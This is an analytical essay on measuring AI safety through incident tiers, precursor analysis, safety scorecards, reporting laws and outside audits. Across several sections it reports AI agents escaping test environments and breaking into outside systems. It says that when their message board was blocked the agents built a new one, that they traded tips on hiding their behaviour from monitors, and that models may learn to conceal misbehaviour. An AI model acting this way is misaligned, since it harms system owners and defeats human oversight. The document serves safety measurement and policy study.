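Even this bound is too optimistic, because the trials are not independent. The developers use similar methods and training data and hire from the same small group of researchers. In the extreme case, a flaw in one company's models would be present in all nine companies' models, so the 27 developer-years would count as only three trials and the exact formula would give an upper bound of 63% a year. The risk also changes as models become more capable, so a year without a disaster is poor evidence about the risk from later, more capable models.

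A developer could make its record look more impressive by counting decisions instead of years, even though this adds no evidence about future disasters. Anthropic's agents made more than 1 billion decisions on its main platform in August 2026. If none of them led to disaster, the upper bound is about three disasters per billion decisions. If the agents made another billion decisions in September, three disasters that month would still be consistent with the August record.

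Tests can provide far more trials than real use, since a developer could run 3,000 simulated tasks in an afternoon. If an agent behaved well in all of them, the upper bound on the rate of serious misbehaviour would be one in 1,000 tasks, provided that real tasks resemble the simulated ones. A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day could still have 1,000 cases of serious misbehaviour daily.

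Progress is as hard to demonstrate as safety. Suppose each of the nine developers halves its yearly risk of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of a decade without a disaster would rise from 40% to 64%, so such a decade would be only weak evidence that the risk had fallen.

### From Texas City to four tiers

Oil refineries rarely explode, so their managers have the same difficulty. Before the Texas City disaster, BP mistakenly judged process safety by its injury rates, which were easy to collect. An independent panel (the Baker Panel), led by former US secretary of state James Baker, criticised this in January 2007 after reviewing the company's five American refineries.

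Everyday injuries and explosions have different causes. Refinery workers mostly get hurt when they fall, strain their backs or cut their hands. At Texas City, operators who were restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which gushed out of a vent stack and caught fire. Non-slip boots might have lowered the injury rate, but they would not have stopped the tower from overflowing.

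The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and that most start-ups of the unit had involved high liquid levels in the tower. Managers had not investigated these events. These near misses were better evidence of the risk of a disaster than the injury rate, which did not include them because nobody was hurt.

The Board asked the industry to develop a standard set of indicators, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754. The basic event it tracks is a loss of containment, an unplanned or uncontrolled release of material from the equipment meant to hold it. The standard sorts indicators into four tiers, from the rarest and most serious events to everyday operating discipline. The last column of the table lists possible AI counterparts.

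| Tier | At a refinery | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious releases | A release that kills someone, forces neighbours to evacuate or causes a costly fire | An AI system contributes to a death or shuts down a hospital's computers |
| 2. Smaller releases | A release that causes a lesser injury or a small fire | An agent breaks into an outside system or deletes a customer's files, with limited damage |
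| 3. Challenges to safety systems | Pressure rises so high that a relief valve has to open | An agent tries to leave its test environment and the last barrier stops it |
| 4. Operating discipline | Overdue inspections, late repairs and missed training | Agents running without monitoring, late reviews of alarms and skipped tests |

On this scale the Medicare breach would be in tier 2, since the agent ran commands and wrote files on a government server but apparently read no medical records. The share of alarms that staff review within OpenAI's 30-minute target would be a tier 4 indicator. BP's injury rate would not be on the scale unless the injuries came from a release.

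Companies are supposed to publish their figures for tiers 1 and 2, which are defined precisely enough to compare, with thresholds for injuries, costs and the quantity released. Tiers 3 and 4 are mainly for use within a plant, because they depend on how it is designed and run. A refinery with more relief valves will record more valve openings. Similarly, a developer that adds a barrier around its agents gets another place to record escape attempts, and it would be unfair to rank it below a company without that barrier.

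Containment suits agents better than it suits other AI risks. An agent is either inside the systems it has permission to use or outside them, and its logs should show which. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions stays within its permissions, so a count of escapes would miss it, just as BP's count of injuries missed the overfilled towers. Developers would need separate tiers, with different events, for harm from conversations.

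### Measuring how close a disaster came

The four tiers separate serious events from minor ones, but two events in the same tier can differ greatly in how close they came to disaster, which nuclear regulators have a way to estimate. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor's core melted.

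Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has systematically looked for such precursors. Its analysts start with a model of the combinations of failures that could damage a reactor's core. For each real event, they set the probability of whatever failed to 1 and calculate the chance that the remaining protections would also have failed. An event counts as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in 1,000.

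An analyst could treat an agent's escape in the same way. Suppose an agent gets out of its test environment, and that a disaster would require three more things to happen, with these invented probabilities:

- The monitor misses the escape: 1 in 10
- The agent reaches a system that it could damage severely: 1 in 20
- Staff fail to stop it in time: 1 in 5

If a monitor has a one in 10 chance of missing an escape, and a missed escape has a one in 100 chance of causing a disaster, then an escape has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. If the monitor is switched off, that chance rises to one in 100. A simple count records each event as one escape, although the second is ten times more likely to cause a disaster.

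The method can also estimate risk before a disaster happens. A developer with five escapes a year, each with a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster, has a yearly risk of about 0.5% from escapes of this kind. Under the rule of three, one developer would need 600 years without a disaster to establish an upper bound that low.

The weak point of this method is its probabilities. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, and those failures don't involve deliberate evasion. An AI agent capable of escaping may also be good at avoiding the monitor, so the chance of a missed escape could be 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 10. That change alone would multiply the risk estimate by five. For now, AI precursor scores are more useful for deciding which incidents to investigate first than for telling the public how large the risk is.

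Some events at OpenAI deserved such an investigation. The Indian Express reports that before the Hugging Face breach, sustained activity by agents had caused an outage of an internal system. Staff investigated, fixed the flaw and resumed the tests, but the agents found other ways to reach the internet and communicate. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped agents from posting messages to each other after an internal security incident on 4 July, but the agents set up a new message board. In each case the company closed the route the agents had used, but a precursor analysis would have required someone to estimate how likely they were to find another.

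### The dispute over Heinrich's triangle

Counting small events helps prevent disasters only if the two are connected. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, made the best-known argument that they are. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle, and many concluded that they could reduce the major injuries at the top by reducing the less serious accidents below.

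Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check the ratio, and later data give the theory mixed support. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, recorded injuries and illnesses in private industry fell 44% between 2003 and 2018, from 5.0 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers. The rate of fatal injuries among all workers fell only about 12%, from 4.0 to 3.5 per 100,000. If all injuries shared the same causes, the two rates should have fallen by more similar percentages. Some of the gap may be due to employers reporting fewer minor injuries, since a death is much harder to hide. In Finnish construction, Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that deaths were more frequent in years with fewer reported accidents.

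Yorio and Moore (2018), however, studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that those with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. These results are compatible if some small accidents share their causes with fatal ones and others do not. Martin and Black (2015) looked at injuries in seven large companies and judged that only about a fifth could realistically have been fatal or life-changing. A trip on a stair and a near miss from a falling steel beam would each count once in the triangle, although only the near miss is strong evidence about the risk of death.

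There is a good case for applying the triangle to agents. In both the wiki and Medicare cases, an agent met an obstacle while looking for information and found a way around it. Jose and Thomas quote the Australian prime minister's complaint that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". The same behaviour could do far more damage at a hospital or a power company. Which system an agent runs into is partly chance, so fewer small break-ins should mean fewer large ones.

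The case against is also strong, because some disasters would not start with small events of the same kind. A group that wants to make a biological weapon needs to succeed only once, and thousands of rude or inaccurate answers to other users would give no warning of it. The ratio between small and large events may also change with each model. A more capable agent could make fewer mistakes but do more damage with each one, so a developer could not safely apply the ratio from an earlier model to a new one.

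When AI developers find small misbehaviour, they often train the model to stop it, and the model may learn to hide it instead, which is a problem Heinrich did not have. The small events would then disappear from the data while the danger remained. Something similar happens when employers punish workers for reporting injuries, but industrial equipment does not learn to hide its faults. Developers can partly guard against this by keeping some of their monitoring methods out of training, so that the model cannot adapt to them.

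Developers should therefore count small events separately by type. Suppose a company records 950 offensive replies and 50 escape attempts in one year. The next year, offensive replies halve to 475 and escape attempts double to 100. The total falls by 42.5%, from 1,000 to 575, even though the events most likely to precede a disaster have doubled.

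## Scorecards that combine many indicators

Keeping indicators separate can leave a reader with dozens of figures. A journalist who compares nine developers, or a customer who has to pick one, usually wants a ranking instead. A composite score provides this by combining many indicators into one number or grade. Its authors build it in five steps:

1. Choose the indicators.
2. Gather evidence on each company.
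3. Grade the evidence on a common scale.
4. Decide how much weight each grade gets.
5. Average the weighted grades.

If a company's grades are g₁, g₂ and so on, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, then

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Scorecard authors make judgements at every step, not just the fourth. For example, leaving out an indicator is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

### The AI Safety Index

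The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine developers and has 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company letter grades for whole domains, such as governance, rather than for individual indicators.

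Not every expert graded every domain. Within a domain there were no fixed weights, so each expert decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then took the plain average of the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero, and a plus or minus changes the value by 0.3. The Future of Life Institute gives these results:

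| Developer | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
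| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

(News reports are not always a safe substitute for the table. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, which is the wrong way round.)

The experts graded against absolute standards, so Anthropic's C+ doesn't mean it is slightly better than average. Grades are lowest for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in that category.

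OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, 0.02 points short of another C+. A single expert could have raised OpenAI's score by about that much by changing one C to a B, even in a domain that all seven experts graded. The institute had also added two indicators and a new expert since the previous edition, so a drop this small is weak evidence of a change at the company.

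### What the 37 indicators cover

The table groups the indicators by what they are evidence of. The last column shows what each group's share of the overall score would be if the experts weighted all indicators within a domain equally, which they did not have to do.

| Kind | Examples | Indicators | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety effort | Publishing safety research, supporting outside researchers | 2 | 8% |
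| Safety measures | Tests before release, watermarks, safety frameworks | 18 | 59% |
| Test results | Four sets of safety benchmarks | 4 | 7% |
| Realised harm | Major incidents and the company's response | 1 | 2% |
| Disclosure | Publishing instructions given to the model, answering the institute's survey | 12 | 24% |

Some indicators could go in another row. The disclosure row includes all ten indicators from the information-sharing domain, two of which record whether a company has signed up to safety commitments. Moving those two to the measures row would give 20 indicators for measures and 10 for disclosure. Military use of AI is under measures because it partly concerns the limits that companies set. It could also go under realised harm, since the evidence includes reports that Claude may have played a part in a deadly strike on a school in Iran. Even then, only two of the 37 indicators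 would cover harm.

Only one of the nine indicators in the "Current Harms" domain is about major incidents. Four are benchmarks, three cover watermarks, privacy and protection against the removal of safeguards, and one covers military use. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that relying on benchmarks and documented incidents "likely understates the true scope of harm". It names psychosis, wrongful deaths and the loss of independent thinking among the harms that benchmarks do not capture.

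The incident evidence is also hard to compare. OpenAI's entry describes lawsuits over deaths and the use of ChatGPT by people accused of killings, while Mistral's describes hackers stealing the company's own code. The entries lack a measure of exposure.

Even so, incidents can greatly affect a grade. xAI's model matched or beat Google DeepMind's average score in all four sets of benchmarks, yet xAI got an F for current harms and DeepMind got a C. The experts criticised xAI for Grok's mass production of sexualised images. DeepMind also has better watermarks, but the images probably counted for far more than one ninth of xAI's grade.

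### How weights change a ranking

As in Artificial Analysis' safety index, the weights can decide who ranks higher. Suppose a scorecard has three domains and two developers, with these invented scores:

| | Frameworks | Disclosure | Harm record | Average with equal weights | Average with harm counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Developer B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

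Developer A scores higher with equal weights, and Developer B scores higher if the harm record counts double. Both sets of weights are defensible. An official who checks whether companies have the required documents might prefer equal weights, while a parent might prefer to give the harm record more weight.

Changing the domain weights can't reverse the ranking of two companies if one does at least as well as the other in every domain. This is nearly true of the top three companies in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic's letter grades are equal to or better than OpenAI's in all six domains, and OpenAI's are equal to or better than DeepMind's. The one known exception is risk assessment, where Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ but OpenAI is slightly ahead. The order of the top three is therefore very robust to changes in the domain weights.

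Meta's fourth place is less secure. If the letter grades are converted back to numbers and the other five domains are weighted equally, Alibaba Cloud overtakes Meta once current harms make up more than 39% of the score. On current harms alone, Meta would be joint sixth.

Outsiders cannot do this calculation exactly, because the institute publishes only letter grades for the domains. OpenAI and DeepMind have the same grades for risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. OpenAI is one step ahead in frameworks, existential safety and governance. Each step is worth 0.3, so three steps divided by six domains make a gap of 0.15. The published gap is 0.27. The other 0.12 comes from differences too small to change a grade, which could be in any domain.

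Letter grades can hide large differences in domain scores. Alibaba Cloud's grades are the same as Z.ai's in five domains and better in governance, but Z.ai has the higher overall score. This is possible because an F seems to cover every score from zero to just under 0.7. Publishing the domain scores to two decimal places would solve the problem and let readers apply their own weights.

A plain average also lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing helps offset its D+ for existential safety, though publishing more documents would not help anyone control a dangerous model. A scorecard could instead give each company its lowest domain grade. Anthropic and OpenAI would then tie on D+, DeepMind would get a D and the other six an F. That rule suits risks where one failure could be catastrophic, but it makes the result depend on existential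 safety, the domain that sceptics are most likely to reject. Leaving that domain out would raise the average of each company's letter grades without changing the companies' ranking.

The compilers of a scorecard also have to decide how to treat missing results. None of the four sets of benchmarks has results for Meta's model, so the experts had to grade Meta's current harms with four of the nine indicators blank. In one set, Stanford's HELM Safety, DeepMind's Gemini has an accuracy of 0.00 on a test of social bias. That may be a technical failure, since the other models scored between 0.14 and 1.00. Gemini's listed average, 0.87, is the mean of its other four test results. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and move Gemini from joint fourth to seventh of the eight models.

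### Objections to the index

The index depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also left out some important subjects, such as spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose information about them.

Axios reports that five of the nine companies completed the survey. Those five hold the top five places. Perhaps companies that take safety seriously are more willing to answer questions about it, but answering also gives the experts more to credit and is itself one of the 37 indicators. An F can therefore mean that a company behaves badly or that outsiders don't know what it does. The experts disagreed about this when they assessed the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reports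 of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

A related objection is that the index rewards disclosure more than conduct. One indicator measures how openly a company describes its methods for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities, so a company could score well by fully describing weak methods. The best reply is that disclosure lets others find the weakness. The experts also considered conduct when they knew about it. They found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company. Companies that journalists cover less are less likely to lose marks this way.

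The experts' discretion is harder to defend in its present form. Several of them share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that everyone chose C or that half chose A and half chose F. Fixed weights would be more consistent, but somebody would still have to choose them, and they could produce silly results. With equal weights, signing a public statement on superintelligence would count as much as reporting serious incidents to governments. It would be better to publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the experts who gave them.

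Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index's method penalises open models, because business customers decide how to adapt and deploy them and can add their own safety controls. Mistral is partly right, since one indicator counts against companies that release their weights without protection against the removal of safeguards. But another gives credit for letting users run a model privately, which released weights make possible.

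Most of Mistral's low grades have little to do with openness. It has no published safety framework, whistleblowing policy or public bug bounty, and a company with open models could have all three. A model with open weights can also do well on benchmarks. On a Stanford benchmark of how often models refuse requests that break laws or company policies, Mistral's model scored 0.40, while Z.ai's, which is also open, scored 0.94, the best result. According to eNCA, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the institute contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

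### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Mistral also did poorly on a scorecard where open models have an advantage. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each, of what they disclose about their main model. The five companies with open models averaged 50 points, and the eight with closed models averaged 35. Mistral scored 18 and got none of the 34 points for information about data, computing power and other resources.

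Wan and colleagues assessed one of Mistral's closed models, so the score doesn't measure its open models. But Mistral also withholds information about the training data for its open models. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's general policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." This policy is in tension with Mistral's argument that open models allow independent scrutiny.

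The scoring leaves less room for discretion than the AI Safety Index's does. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, and settled the rest by discussion. Raters can also agree more easily on yes-or-no questions about disclosure than on the quality of a company's governance.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI describes this as a decline in transparency after a year of improvement. But between 2024 and 2025 the researchers changed which companies they scored, how they collected information and most of the criteria, so the 17-point fall may partly reflect those changes.

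Much of the fall in the overall average is due to the change in which companies were included. The nine companies that took part in both years averaged 49 in 2025, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. The returning companies lost only about 6 points on average, roughly a third of the overall fall. Some individual scores changed much more, with IBM gaining 31 points and Mistral losing 37.

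Scores also depend on how the information is collected. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to fill in reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of that year's rise. In 2025 only seven of the 13 companies prepared reports. Those seven averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Discussions with companies after the initial scoring then raised the scores by almost 10 points on average, so the index partly measures companies' willingness to work with the researchers.

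The criteria changed even more. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and 9 were unchanged. Some became stricter. For example, a company could previously get a point for a vague list of its model's abilities, but now has to name the ones it specifically trained for. Others became easier, such as one that now requires only the five largest data sources instead of all of them. It is therefore unclear whether the new criteria lowered the average, or by how much.

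Some of the decline is real, because companies stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. In 2025 neither company gave the equivalent information for its newer model. A fair estimate of the trend would compare only the nine returning companies on the nine unchanged indicators, though nine indicators are too few to represent transparency as a whole.

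Even an accurate transparency score is weak evidence of how safe a product is. A developer could fully describe a dangerous model, and many of the 100 indicators cover subjects such as water use and the company's organisation chart. IBM scored 95 points, the highest in the index's history, so outsiders can learn a lot about its model. But that model is not necessarily safer than the one from Anthropic, which scored 46.

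The total can also be a poor guide to openness about safety. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, scored 72, and OpenAI scored 35. But on the ten indicators that cover a model's risks and the measures against them, OpenAI got seven points and Writer got four. These indicators are more useful when read one by one, because they show which safety claims outsiders can check. Eight of the 13 companies list the safety measures they built into their model through training. Only three publish results on how well those measures work, and none provides the code and test questions that outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

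## Reporting duties, outside checks and incentives to distort figures

Scorecards can cover only what companies disclose, and until recently companies decided almost all of that themselves. Three American states and the European Union now require some disclosure, mostly about safety measures rather than harm.

### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, use the same two thresholds.

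The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth as many. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to comply with the Act. The table combines the EU rules with the comparison of state laws in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
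| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (frameworks and audits from 2028) | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) |
| Safety effort | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No public figures |
| Safety measures | A safety framework and a report on each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | A framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
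| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws requires a developer to publish what it spends on safety, so they would not settle the arguments over the shares of staff and compute devoted to it. They help more with assessing safety measures. In California, a large developer must follow its own framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But because the company writes the framework, a vague promise carries less legal risk than a precise one. The EU's Code leaves less room for vagueness. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it as requiring signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. California requires only a description of how the developer defines its thresholds.

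For each new model, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators, but they choose the tests themselves.

For harm, the three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
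- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

The EU sets a much lower threshold for a serious incident. Its definition includes a single death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, whether the AI system caused it directly or indirectly. A suicide that a chatbot encouraged could therefore be reportable in the EU, but probably not in the three states, because the developer had not lost control of the model.

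The public will see little of what companies report. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymous totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

The state fines are also small. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. A bill analysis from the California Legislature shows that late changes to SB 53 cut the highest fine from $10 million to $1 million.

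### OpenAI's incidents under these laws

After news of the German wiki broke, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the US so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". The laws' definitions mostly support this, as the table shows. The table treats the New York and Illinois laws as if they had already been in force.

| Incident in 2026 | State laws | EU rules |
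|---|---|---|
| Agents use a German wiki as a message board | Only if it counts as deception that raises catastrophic risk | OpenAI filed a report |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Only on the same ground | Probably, as a serious cyberattack |
| An agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | Almost certainly not | Unclear, since the model was experimental and the harm was outside Europe |
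| GPT-5.6 deletes users' files | No | Only if the loss was serious |

The clause on deception is the only part of the state laws that might apply here. According to Nolan, agents on the wiki exchanged tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors, which sounds like deceiving the developer. OpenAI could reply that cheating on timed research tasks does not show a higher risk of mass death. Since the company makes that judgement first, and in private, a regulator might never hear of a doubtful case.

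The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when. OpenAI may have reported as a precaution, so the filing does not prove that the law required it. The deadlines of two and 15 days that Nolan attributes to Article 55 of the AI Act come from the Code. The article itself requires reporting "without undue delay". After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

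If a wider definition of a critical safety incident had covered the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had documented by 12 August, the company would have had to report it by 15 August under New York's deadline or by 27 August under California's. OpenAI wrote to Australia on 10 September. Even under a wider definition, the report would have gone to a state agency, and none of the three laws makes a developer warn the owner of a system that its agents have damaged.

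### Voluntary commitments

OpenAI's reporting framework covers many of the cases that the state laws miss. It applies to training, testing and use by customers. Scripps News lists concealed mistakes, an invented citation and files uploaded to the public internet among the first six cases, none of which would count as a critical safety incident under the state laws. But OpenAI can change the framework at any time, and nobody can fine it for breaking its own rules.

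The White House has also relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled what standards the auditors should apply. The accord could still produce audits a year before Illinois requires them.

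### What an outside check can establish

Outsiders with access to a company's records can check whether published figures match them, and those without access can still judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence given. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report this way and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and questions.

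Neither kind of check covers anything outside its agreed scope. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Nolan reports that the review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued afterwards. The investigators had only a few days at the company's offices. A reader told only that "outside experts investigated" would not know about these limits.

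Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. The AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that groups like METR have to weigh how hard they can press without losing access. METR takes no money from the companies, but that does not solve this problem. Illinois addresses part of the problem by barring auditors from having a financial interest in the developer. The developer must also show them unredacted documents and cannot tie their pay to the result. However, the developer still picks the auditor and may restrict note-taking and copying.

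The Illinois audit will also be narrow. It tests whether a company has complied with the law, including by following its own framework, and examines its internal controls. A developer that followed its procedures could pass even if its models did a lot of harm.

### METR's work at Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup because faster progress leaves less time to develop safeguards, though the speedup is not an indicator of harm.

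METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their combined work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it.

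METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index combining many test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Having several kinds of data helped put each in proportion. Staff with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A company that published only that figure would have given a very different impression from a doubling. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of this kind because no single one tracks automation or its effects perfectly.

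Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators state that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Their agreement let them disclose the redactions and describe what kind of evidence was missing. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

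METR had access to the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

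The public sentence was consistent with that estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this. When an estimate is so close to a threshold, a developer should publish the number and its range rather than which side of the threshold it falls on.

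In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, citing what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

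Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive. He also argued that they could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

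That argument is reasonable, because a description of what speeds up AI research would help competitors. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when it decided what to remove. It could address both concerns by letting a second group of evaluators see the same evidence in confidence and publish whether they agree with METR.

### When an indicator becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law holds that an indicator loses its value as evidence when it becomes a target, because people start to try to improve the figure itself and it stops tracking what it used to.

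Effort shares are easy to distort. Suppose a law required developers to spend 10% of their research compute on safety, and a company spends 6 units out of 100. It could reach 10% by moving 4 units from other research to good safety experiments, as lawmakers would hope. It could also get there by relabeling 4 units of existing work as safety research, or by running about 4.4 extra units of pointless experiments under that label (10.4 out of 104.4 is 10%). Before the law, a company with a 10% share probably cared about safety, but afterwards the share would be much weaker evidence of its motives.

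Test scores can overstate a model's safety even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would refuse 90% of harmful requests in the long run. It tests each version on 200 requests and releases the one with the highest score. By luck alone, that score will typically be about 94%. The remedy is to test the chosen version again on new requests and publish only the second result.

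Setting a target for incident counts can make things worse, not just make the counts uninformative. This could happen if a regulator fined developers $1 million for every incident they reported.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 200 |
| Share the developer detects | 80% | 10% |
| Incidents reported | 80 | 20 |
| Fine | $80 million | $20 million |

Developer B has twice as many incidents as Developer A but pays a quarter as much in fines. It also saves the cost of good monitoring, and if an engineer there proposed better monitoring, adopting it would raise the fine. Bad publicity creates the same incentive, because newspapers would report 80 incidents at Developer A and 20 at Developer B.

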